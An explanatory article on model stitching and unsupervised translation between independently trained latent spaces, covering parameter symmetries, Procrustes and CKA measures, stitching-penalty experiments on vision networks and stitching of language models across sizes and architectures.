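# Model stitching and unsupervised translation between independently trained latent spaces

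## Why can parts of two separately trained networks not simply be swapped?

Model stitching and latent-space translation connect neural networks that were trained separately. Stitching joins the front of one network to the back of another through a small trainable map, called the *stitching layer* or *stitch*. Translation converts one model's internal vectors into vectors that fit another model's space. Both are needed because networks that learn similar things generally do not end up with similar internal vectors, in large part for geometric reasons.

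A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry (the common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero), and passes the result on. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the final output suits the task. The vector a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer, also called an activation. A layer of 512 units produces 512 numbers, so each input becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's *latent space*. Encoders are networks that turn a whole input, such as a text or an image, into a single vector called an *embedding*. A good encoder places texts with similar meanings close together. When two networks are connected, the *sender* supplies the representation and the *receiver*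 takes it as input.

### What training leaves open

Suppose a toy image classifier has two hidden units, one that responds to fur and one that responds to wheels. A photograph of a cat gives (0.9, 0.1). The output layer subtracts the second number from the first and gets 0.8, which means "animal". A second classifier has the same two units in the opposite order. The same photograph gives (0.1, 0.9), its output layer subtracts the first number from the second, and the score is again 0.8. The two classifiers agree on every image. But if we connect the hidden layer of one to the output layer of the other, the cat scores −0.8 and is confidently classified as a "vehicle".

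The general version takes one line of algebra, which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out for a network with two weight matrices, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the hidden units. Reorder the rows of $W_1$ with it and the columns of $W_2$ to match:

$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x) \;=\; W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) \;=\; W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

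The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so reordering the entries before or after it gives the same result. The second works because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. Each hidden layer of a deep network can be reordered independently of the others. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits, and nothing in training favors any one of them.

Reordering is only the simplest case. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many others in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output. If there is no nonlinear function between two layers, any invertible matrix can replace $P$. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow their attention heads to be reordered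 and also allow invertible changes of coordinates inside each head. For an encoder whose training objective depends only on dot products between embeddings, rotating the whole output space changes every embedding but leaves the objective unchanged.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, training with rotated activations gives the same distribution of training trajectories as training with the originals. This does not hold for arbitrary linear changes of the activations. So two runs may well end up with their activations in different orientations just because they started from different random weights.

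These symmetries show that the raw coordinates of two networks would disagree even if both had learned the same function and the same features. They don't show that real networks differ only in their coordinates, since separate runs rarely arrive at exactly the same function and may pick up different features of the data. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, conclude that plugging one network straight into another fails even when the two are identical up to a permutation of units.

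### Three words in two spaces

Suppose two encoders map words to points in the plane.

| Word | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| kitten | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| truck | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, $\cos(u,v) = u\cdot v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In encoder A, "cat" and "kitten" have a cosine of 0.8, "cat" and "truck" 0, and "kitten" and "truck" −0.6. Encoder B gives the same three values. But A's vector for each word has a cosine of 0 with B's vector for the same word, and A's vector for "cat" is identical to B's vector for "truck", so searching B's database with A's "cat" vector would return trucks with a cosine of 1.

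Space B is space A after a quarter turn, $(x, y) \mapsto (-y, x)$. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes the same effect in word embeddings. If one algorithm is trained twice on the same dataset, "cat" points in a different direction each time but keeps its relations to the other words.

Real encoders show the disagreement too. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared different models' embeddings of the same texts without translation. The average cosine similarity between the encoders Granite and GTR was −0.03. When they ranked 8,192 candidate texts by similarity, the correct one ranked about 4,169th on average, close to the average of about 4,096th expected from random guessing.

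### Families of map

Swapping parts requires a map that converts one network's coordinates into the other's. The table lists the candidate maps from least to most flexible, and its last column gives the number of adjustable parameters for embeddings of width 768, a common size.

| Map | What it can do | What it always preserves | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorder coordinates | every individual value | none (768! discrete choices) |
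| Orthogonal | rotate or reflect | lengths, angles, distances | 294,528 |
| Affine | also stretch, shear and shift | straight lines | 590,592 |
| Small multilayer perceptron | bend the space | nothing in general | 1,181,184 (one hidden layer of 768) |

A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network with at least one nonlinear step. The *Procrustes fit* finds the best orthogonal map without a training loop. The rows of a matrix $X$ are the sender's vectors, and the rows of $Y$ are the receiver's vectors for the same inputs. If $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the map is $UV^\top$. Given "cat" and "kitten" from the table above, the fit returns the quarter turn, which also maps "truck" correctly, although "truck" was not used in the fit. If the two spaces differ in width, the narrower one can be padded with zeros.

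The more flexible the map between two spaces, the less its success proves about the structure they already shared. If a rotation carries one space onto another, the relative distances must already have agreed, since a rotation cannot alter them. A nonlinear map can create agreement, and Ramidi and Scharp warn that it can obscure whether the shared structure was there beforehand. Even an affine map, given 500 example pairs at width 768, can generally fit *any* pairing perfectly, including a random one, so only performance on inputs outside the fit counts as evidence. *DuoJEPA* (2026), a study of translation between encoders for different kinds of data, tests the hypothesis that two spaces differ mainly by orientation. It fits a scaled rotation, an unconstrained linear map and, as a control, a rotation on shuffled pairs, and scores all three out of sample. Bansal and colleagues use a different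 control for stitches, attaching an untrained, random sender to check whether the stitch alone could explain the success.

Failure under a very rigid map is also ambiguous. The ReLU rescaling described above does not change the function a network computes, but it is not a rotation, so a Procrustes fit could do badly on two networks that compute exactly the same function.

### With and without pairs

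Fitting a map is easy with *paired data*, where both models have encoded the same inputs, or inputs known to correspond, such as an image and its caption. It is harder with unpaired data, where one has a set of vectors from each model but doesn't know which ones correspond. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as circular, because the Procrustes fit requires the correspondence to find the map, while a standard assignment algorithm requires the map to find the correspondence. When both are unknown, one must search for them together, and the search has many false solutions.

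It may still be possible to match two spaces without paired examples, because the shape of the data carries information. If the labels are removed from the three-word example, each space still has one pair of points with a cosine of 0.8, one with 0 and one with −0.6. Only "cat" belongs to both the 0.8 pair and the 0 pair, so it can be identified, and the other two words follow. If the three words were all 120 degrees apart, all six possible matchings would fit equally well. *Jointly Embedding Multiple Single-Cell Omics Measurements* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same limit in high dimensions, where the relative orientation of two perfectly round Gaussian clouds cannot be determined from their shapes. Unpaired methods therefore assume that the data are asymmetric and that both models represent them with the same asymmetry. The most ambitious version of this assumption is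 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on one shared geometry as they grow.

"Unpaired" covers two tasks that differ considerably in difficulty. In *matching*, both models have encoded the same or largely the same inputs, so the vectors have true partners in the other set, and only the pairing is missing. In *translation*, as Jha and colleagues define it, a vector may have no partner. The method must produce a vector close to the one the receiving model's encoder would have given for the same text, without access to that text.

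### Scores and what they hide

Researchers grade a translation on held-back pairs, even when the method itself used none. The most obvious score is the mean cosine similarity between each translated vector and its true target, but it can mislead because wrong answers also score high when all the vectors in a space point in roughly the same direction. For Granite embeddings translated into the space of another encoder, GTE, Jha and colleagues report a mean cosine of 0.87 for their own translator and 0.85 for a baseline that assigns each text a vector from a known list of candidates. Yet the translator ranked the correct text first 95% of the time, and the baseline almost never did.

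Retrieval scores avoid this. They are based on where the true match ranks when all the candidates in the receiver's space are sorted by their similarity to the translated vector. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the true match comes first. *Mean rank* is its average position, where 1 is ideal and about half the number of candidates is chance. Both depend on the size of the pool, since ranking first among 10 candidates is much easier than ranking first among 8,192. The fraction of samples closer than the true match (*FOSCTTM*), which Liu and colleagues used for measurements on single cells, removes most of that dependence by dividing the number of closer candidates by the size of the pool. Perfect alignment gives 0 and random matching gives 0.5. A value of 0.15 means that the map has found real structure, but in a pool of 1,000, about 150 wrong candidates still rank ahead of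 the right one.

Linear *CKA*, centered kernel alignment, needs no map at all. It compares two latent spaces through their internal similarities. With $X$ and $Y$ holding the two models' vectors for the same inputs in the same order, and with the mean of each column subtracted,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The numerator equals the result of a more intuitive procedure: list the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each space, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1. Rotating either space or enlarging it uniformly changes nothing, so the two word spaces above have a CKA of exactly 1. Stretching one direction more than another does change it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it so: they prove that a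 score which ignores every invertible linear change cannot tell representations apart once these have as many independent dimensions as there are data points.

CKA comes out too high when it is computed from few examples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected estimator for which a value near zero means no more agreement than chance. CKA also gives equal weight to everything in a representation. Bansal and colleagues imagine appending 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. This lowers CKA, even though any later layer could ignore the noise. They prefer the *stitching penalty*, which is the stitched network's error minus the intact receiver's error.

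### Three senses of "equivalent"

Claims that two networks are equivalent run together at least three ideas.

*Same outputs* means that the networks give the same answer to every input. Agreement on a test set is weaker, since the networks may differ on other inputs. *Interchangeable parts* means that a piece of one network can replace the corresponding piece of the other when a map from some agreed family connects it to the rest of that network. *Same information used* means that both networks rely on the same features of the input.

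Two networks can produce the same outputs but represent their inputs differently. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built small ReLU networks for the XOR problem, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Some of these networks computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated tables of pairwise similarities, while others computed different functions and had highly correlated tables. This can happen because a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero has no effect on the output but still enters every similarity calculation, and copying or enlarging it can swamp the units that do affect the output. A similarity score alone therefore cannot show whether two networks compute the same thing. These examples were constructed in networks with one hidden layer,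 and they do not show that ordinary training produces such extremes. Theiss and colleagues also find that choosing the solution with the smallest weights can restore a unique geometry.

Two parts can be stitched together successfully even if they encode different information. If every fire engine in the training photographs is red and every taxi is yellow, a sender that encodes only colour could work with a receiver that normally relies on shape. The stitch can convert "red" into the numbers the receiver normally receives for a fire engine. The stitched network would score well on similar photographs but would mistake a yellow fire engine for a taxi.

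### Relatives and strangers

A *lineage* is a family of models that descend from one training run by fine-tuning (further training on new data), distillation (training one model to imitate another) or merging (combining the weights of several). Fine-tuned relatives start from the same weights, so they can inherit the same coordinates, and the obstacle described so far may hardly arise. Three of the encoders that Jha and colleagues compared without translation, GTE, E5 and Stella, build on the same older language model, BERT. Matching their raw vectors directly picked out the right text from 8,192 at least 99% of the time, although the cosines were only 0.38 to 0.68. The rate was zero between encoders with different backbones. Shared descent is the most likely explanation, so a successful connection between two related models is weak evidence that unrelated models can be connected.

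The question matters in practice for models from unrelated lineages. Companies store embeddings of private documents in databases, and someone who steals a database without access to the encoder has only vectors in unknown coordinates. Jha and colleagues argue that the unknown coordinates don't protect the documents if an attacker can translate the vectors into the space of a model he controls without any matched examples.

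## How is a stitching layer trained, and how well do stitched networks work?

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015). They used a linear stitch to connect the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and they called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs". Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) report in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that these hybrids approach the accuracy of the original networks in many cases. When the stitch is close to the input, this can happen even if the two networks learned different tasks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a scene-recognition network, where certain early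 layers were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier. This is probably because early layers detect generic features such as curves, which are useful for both tasks.

### The penalty, defined

Bansal and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement. Let $A$ be the receiver, $A_{>\ell}$ the part of it that comes after layer $\ell$, and $r$ the function that computes the sender's representation of an input. The best error that a stitched network can reach is

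$$\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A) \;=\; \inf_{s\,\in\,\mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big).$$

The composition reads from right to left: the input goes through the sender $r$, then the stitch $s$, then the remaining layers of the receiver. $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the family of stitches allowed. The infimum is the lowest error that stitches in this family can reach or come arbitrarily close to. In these terms, the stitching penalty is $\mathcal{L}_\ell(r;A)-\mathcal{L}(A)$, which for classifiers comes in percentage points of error. A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's representation serves the receiver at least as well as the receiver's own early layers did. (The paper prints "non-negative" here, which has the sign the wrong way round.)

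The stitching penalty depends on the direction. Network 1's representations may work well as input to network 2's later layers even when the reverse fails. A symmetric score such as CKA cannot show this difference.

Researchers can't compute the infimum exactly, so they train the stitch by gradient descent on the task's training images and measure the penalty on test images. Training can get stuck on a poor stitch, so a high measured penalty may reflect bad training rather than incompatible networks. Csiszárik and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results, and it matters a good deal for large models.

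The family $\mathcal{S}$ has to be simple, since the success of a very flexible map proves little. Bansal and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where one retrains all of the receiver's upper layers, the error can be about the same whether or not the sender was trained.

### What Bansal and colleagues did

Their main experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They also used the 50-layer ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They froze both halves and trained only the stitching layer.

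A convolutional layer produces a grid of image positions, with one number per channel at each position. The stitch is a *1×1 convolution*, which multiplies the list of numbers at every position by the same matrix. It can mix channels, but it can't move information from one part of the image to another. Between two layers of 64 channels, it has only 4,096 weights. Bansal and colleagues put a batch normalisation step, which standardises each channel's mean and spread, before and after the convolution. This makes training easier without expanding what functions the stitch can represent. They also tried stitches that cover wider patches, up to 9×9, and the error hardly changed. For transformers, the stitch is one matrix applied separately to each token (a patch of an image or a piece of a word).

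Model stitching can help decide between two hypotheses about what training does. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internal representations that are incompatible with those of other runs. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. If the second scenario is right, swapping the early layers of two good networks should cause little loss in performance, and the early layers of a better network should improve a worse one.

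To test exchangeability, they trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using six designs that included a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. They stitched each pair at many depths, and the penalty was at most about 3 points. Networks trained on disjoint halves of the data gave similar results. When they stitched networks trained without labels (using SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) into a ResNet-50 trained on labelled ImageNet images, the penalty was at most about 5 points. For a SimCLR pair on CIFAR-10, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. They concluded that the differences CKA detected were mostly in directions that don't matter for classification.

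The control with an untrained sender qualifies this. In the later layers, a random sender gives a high penalty, as it should if the stitching layer isn't solving the task by itself. But in the first few layers, the penalty is low even with random weights, because an untrained early layer scrambles the image very little and a receiver with most of its layers intact can still recover what it needs. Low penalties near the input are therefore very little evidence that two networks learned the same thing, and the case for the Anna Karenina scenario has to rest on the middle and late layers.

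As predicted, layers from better networks also improved weaker ones. The lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images, attached to the upper layers of one trained on 10,000, did better than the 10,000-image network did alone. Layers from longer training runs also improved a network whose training was stopped halfway, and layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, though not the other way round. These results weren't guaranteed, since a network trained on more data might have learned different features that the weaker network's upper layers couldn't use.

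The first half of the sender's layers worked as well as the receiver's own even when the sender had been trained only to tell animals from objects, or with half of its labels randomised. They did worse only when all of the labels were random.

These results favour the "Anna Karenina" view, that successful networks learn similar representations, over the "snowflakes" view, that each network learns its own. But they cover only image classification, and only pairs of networks with the same architecture apart from width. Bansal and colleagues warn that stitching across architectures is tricky and needs a careful choice of stitch family.

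### Three objectives for training a stitch

Let $a(x)$ be the sender's representation of an input $x$ at the joint, and $b(x)$ the receiver's representation at the same place. Let $T$ be the receiver's remaining layers up to its final features, and $h$ the small classifier that turns those features into an answer.

**Direct matching** trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations at the joint. For a linear stitch this is a least-squares problem. With the sender's vectors as the rows of $X$ and the receiver's as the rows of $Y$,

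$$\min_M \|XM-Y\|_F^2, \qquad M = X^{+}Y,$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. If $M$ must be orthogonal, the solution is the Procrustes fit. Direct matching needs no labels and doesn't run the receiver's upper layers at all, which makes it cheap.

**Task-loss matching** trains the stitch only to make the final answers correct:

$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(h(T(s(a(x_i)))),\, y_i\big).$$

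Here $y_i$ is the correct label. Csiszárik and colleagues mostly used the intact receiver's output as the target instead, and found that the choice of target made little difference.

**Final-feature matching** sits between these two. The stitch must make the receiver's last-layer features come out as they would in the intact receiver:

$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|T(s(a(x_i))) - T(b(x_i))\big\|^2.$$

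It needs no labels either, but every training step has to pass through the receiver's upper layers.

Direct matching and task-loss matching can disagree. Suppose the receiver's representation has two coordinates. One ranges evenly from −10 to 10 and has no effect on the answer. The other is +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and it determines the answer. The sender encodes both, but the stitch can carry only one number across. Direct matching by least squares keeps the wide coordinate, because dropping the narrow one adds an average squared error of only 0.01. The stitched network then does no better than guessing. Task-loss matching keeps the narrow coordinate, so the network classifies every animal correctly even though the average squared error is about 33.

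Csiszárik and colleagues found the same thing in real networks. They stitched together pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights, using a plain 10-layer network and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and an Inception network on a set of celebrity faces. Task-loss matching clearly beat least-squares matching when the stitch could carry only 4, 8 or 16 independent directions, and there was still a gap when linear stitches were unrestricted. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching nearly always recovered the receiver's accuracy. At the worst joint, right after the first convolution, the stitched network still kept 80% of it. Least-squares matching did fairly well at many joints, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

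Csiszárik and colleagues also tried to make the stitching layer sparse, so that each unit in the receiver would draw on only a few units in the sender. If two networks differed only in the order of their units, this should not reduce accuracy. With 80–90% of the entries set to zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped drastically. Task-loss matching did better, but they conclude that two networks typically can't be related just by pairing up their units.

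Stitching works best when the layer is first fit by least squares and then trained on the task loss. Task-loss training that starts from random weights sometimes ends in a poor solution, while training that starts from the least-squares fit does consistently well.

Task-loss matching does not keep the stitched vectors close to the ones the receiver normally gets. As training went on, the stitched network improved while its vectors grew *less* similar to the receiver's own by CKA. Csiszárik and colleagues then stitched a network to itself and, by adding a loss term that penalized high CKA, pushed the CKA below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. So a stitch can succeed with vectors quite unlike the ones it replaces, which is one reason researchers disagree about what a successful stitch proves.

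### Large vision models

Most of the networks above were small and had trained on the same data. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, tested much less similar pairs of *vision foundation models*, which are large transformers trained on very large image collections so that others can reuse them for many tasks. Their main pair was DINOv2, trained on about 142 million images without any text, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text. Both have 24 layers. The stitch was a small multilayer perceptron, which is more flexible than the linear stitches of Bansal and colleagues.

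The main test was on fMoW, a satellite image dataset with 62 categories such as airfield and port. Mai and colleagues used a balanced subset with 14,260 training images and 1,612 test images. For reference, they trained a linear classifier on top of each intact, frozen model, a method called *linear probing*. DINOv2 scored 46.7% and SigLIP2 scored 53.5%.

With DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP2 as the receiver, a stitch at layer 2 trained only on the task loss reached 25.1% accuracy, less than half of what SigLIP2 achieves by itself. Mai and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. The training signal must pass back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch, the only trainable part, and guides it poorly when its starting weights are random. Direct matching brought the stitched vectors very close to the receiver's own at the joint, but the small remaining errors grew through the frozen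 layers, so the final features were much further off.

Their remedy is to train first with final-feature matching and then with the task loss, which raised accuracy at layer 2 from 25.1% to 51.7%. The table gives accuracy on fMoW by the layer at which the models were joined. The last two rows are a control, explained below, which the paper tabulates for only some layers.

| Sender → receiver, training | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
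|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, task loss only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, direct matching first | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final features first | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, task loss only | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, direct matching first | 35.8 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
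| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, final features first | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| DINOv2 stitched to itself | – | 41.5 | – | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| SigLIP2 stitched to itself | – | 50.5 | – | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

(For DINOv2 into SigLIP2 with final features first, other tables in the same paper give 55.8 at layer 6 and 59.3 at layer 10.)

The large improvement at layer 2, from 25.1% to 51.7%, shows that a good stitch existed and that training with the task loss alone had failed to find it. Someone who used only the task loss would have wrongly concluded that these two models are incompatible near the input. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first stage of training, since a stitch trained on final features alone, with a linear probe on top, already scores 51.4%. The result doesn't show that the stitched network is better than its parts, because it still scores slightly below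 the 53.5% that SigLIP2 reaches with a linear probe.

The choice of stitch family also matters. With the same two-stage training, a linear stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 reaches 26.1% at layer 2. At layer 22 it reaches 69.6%, about two points less than the perceptron. A linear map is therefore nearly enough to connect the late layers of these models, but not the early layers in this direction. One would expect the reverse if early layers were generic and late ones specialised. Mai and colleagues hypothesise that the early layers of these models carry features specific to how each was trained.

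### How much of the gain comes from the stitch?

At layer 22, the stitch from SigLIP2 into DINOv2 scores 72.2%, while a linear probe on DINOv2 alone scores 46.7%. The gain may come from the stitch adapting the model to the task rather than from the two models pooling their knowledge, because the stitch was trained on satellite images and the probe's frozen backbone was not.

Mai and colleagues therefore added a *self-stitch* control, in which they inserted the same trainable module at the same depth within a single model, DINOv2, and trained it in the same way. Self-stitched DINOv2 reaches 69.9% at layer 22. The stitched network scores 25.5 points higher than the linear probe on DINOv2, but the module alone accounts for 23.2 of those points, so the other model contributes at most 2.3.

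That remainder is probably real, though small. The stitched network was right and self-stitched DINOv2 wrong on 163 of the 1,612 test images, and the reverse was true on 126. The net gain of 37 images is a little over two standard errors. Similar gains elsewhere are more persuasive. At layer 22, DINOv2 into SigLIP2 beat both self-stitched models on fMoW, on a set of butterfly and moth species (92.8% against 91.2% for the better control), on aircraft models (92.4% against 91.2%), and very slightly on labelling each pixel of a scene. The claim that stitched models "consistently" win is a bit too strong, since there are exceptions such as SigLIP2 into DINOv2, which fell just short of self-stitched DINOv2 on aircraft at the same layer.

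The margins look larger at shallower joints, for instance six to eight points at layer 14, but the control is less trustworthy there. At layer 6, both self-stitched models score below their own linear probes. A self-stitch could in principle pass every vector through unchanged and keep the intact model's score, so its training must have gone wrong. Beating a badly trained control isn't strong evidence of pooled knowledge, so the late layers give the fairer comparison.

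Accuracy also depends on which model is the sender. CLIP, an older image-and-text model, is weaker than DINOv2 on this task. With CLIP as the sender and DINOv2 as the receiver, accuracy at layer 22 was 64.0%, compared with 60.7% for self-stitched CLIP and 69.9% for self-stitched DINOv2. With DINOv2 as the sender and CLIP as the receiver, it was 71.9%. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards image details that no receiver can restore, while a weak receiver can still use a rich representation well. This agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found for small networks.

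A stitch could also be trained once and used for several tasks. Mai and colleagues trained stitches on 1.1 million general images instead of on the test domain, using only final-feature matching. These stitches scored within a point of the task-specific ones on fMoW, and did as well or better on the butterflies and moths.

### The Stitch Tree

This reusability could reduce the computation needed by some chatbots that interpret images. These chatbots run two or more vision models side by side because each picks up different details, but every additional model has to run in full. Mai and colleagues propose a *Stitch Tree*, in which the models share the early layers of one of them and then branch through stitches into their own later layers.

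One test of stitching used a chatbot that combines CLIP and DINOv2 with a 3-billion-parameter language model. Running both vision models in full requires 100% more vision computation than running CLIP alone. Branching after layer 14 requires 39% more and recovers 84% of the improvement from adding the second model, while branching after layer 22 requires 4.3% more and recovers 45%.

These percentages are averages over five scores that vary widely. The stitched version recovers about 80% of the improvement on two perception and reasoning scores, but only 12% to 38% on three kinds of question about photographs. The full improvement is also modest. On yes-or-no questions, adding the whole second model raises accuracy from 91.75% to 92.72%. For a system with four vision models, branching after layer 14 cuts the time per image from 96 to 44 milliseconds and roughly halves the memory.

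### Language models

In a transformer language model, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. A stitch takes this vector from a middle layer of the sender and converts it for use in a middle layer of the receiver.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with affine stitches between smaller and larger models of the same family. They used direct matching because sending gradients through half of a language model takes a lot of compute. They trained the stitches in both directions at once and added a term that encourages each to undo the other. The table gives next-token prediction loss on web text, where lower is better.

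| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models, which is fair for GPT-2 but overstated for Gemma. Gemma's loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28. Because the loss is a logarithm, this means the model goes from being about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens to choosing among 27. Every stitched model also does worse than both of its parents, though only slightly for GPT-2 small into medium. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a better sender improves a weaker receiver. The training objective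 may partly explain the different results, since direct matching was also the weaker method for images.

Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, address a different problem, namely where to put the joint. Two models with $n$ blocks each can be joined in $n^2$ ways, and training a stitch for every one is too expensive. They attach a small classifier to each block and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. They then score a joint from block $i$ of the sender to block $j$ of the receiver as

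$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{D\big(P_i^{\text{sender}},\,P_j^{\text{receiver}}\big)}{D\big(P_j^{\text{receiver}},\,P_{j+1}^{\text{receiver}}\big)},$$

where $P$ stands for these probabilities and $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The top of the fraction is small when the two blocks already lead to similar predictions. The bottom is large when the receiver's next block changes the predictions a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that it can absorb a mismatch. In a family of vision transformers, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy lost by stitching, against 0.28 for CKA.

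They then joined the early blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to the later blocks of Llama 3.2 3B and tested the stitched models on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with misconceptions. A stitched model with 2.6 billion parameters scored 0.645 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A 2.7-billion-parameter model whose joint was set by a simple rule based on layer counts scored 0.631. For models about half that size, the scores were 0.593 and 0.576.

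This shows that choosing joints by the score works somewhat better than choosing them by the rule. It doesn't show much about how well stitching works, because Sanyal and colleagues give no results for the two intact Llama models, which are needed to calculate the stitching penalty. They also fine-tuned the stitched models for ten epochs on 60% of the same question set, and don't state that the Llama blocks stayed frozen. If the blocks could change, the fine-tuning may have corrected errors introduced by the stitch. The two Llama models also come from a single release of one family, so the experiment doesn't show whether unrelated language models are compatible.

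### Across families

Attempts to stitch image networks across architectures date from the earliest stitching work. According to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), Lenc and Vedaldi's pairs included AlexNet, the 16-layer VGG-16 and the 50-layer ResNet-50. More recently, Sanyal and colleagues joined ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to Swin-B, a large transformer. One such hybrid reached 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet with less than a quarter of Swin-B's computation, though again only after fine-tuning.

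Kotama and colleagues ran the corresponding test on language models, keeping both models frozen. They joined a Pythia model, a transformer, to an RWKV model, a recurrent network, each with about 7 billion parameters. The recurrent model reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer stores something for every past token.

Their stitch is more elaborate than a single map. Each model has an encoder into a shared latent space and a decoder back out of it. To cross from one model to the other, one encodes with the first model's encoder and decodes with the second model's decoder. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ as the two models' standardised vectors for the same token, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ as their encoded versions, the training loss is, leaving out some noise added for robustness,

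$$\|D_A(z_A)-x_A\|^2 + \|D_B(z_B)-x_B\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z_A-z_B\|^2.$$

The first two terms penalize errors in reconstructing each model's vectors after they are mapped into the shared space and back. The third term, weighted by $\lambda$, pulls the two models' encodings of the same token together. This resembles direct matching, since the loss depends only on activations and not on the final answers. All 32 layers share one set of encoders and decoders, so the same adapter can join the models at different depths without retraining.

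The composed models partly worked. They answered multiple-choice questions, and those whose writing Kotama and colleagues examined produced grammatical text. A hybrid with the first 5 layers from Pythia and the remaining 27 from RWKV was about as accurate as RWKV alone and needed 84.4% less memory for past tokens than a full transformer. But RWKV alone needs no such memory, so this hybrid has no advantage over it. Only one composed model beat RWKV significantly, on one set of science questions, and none matched Pythia on multiple-choice accuracy. The composed models were much worse at predicting the next token on Wikipedia text, which was outside the adapter's training data.

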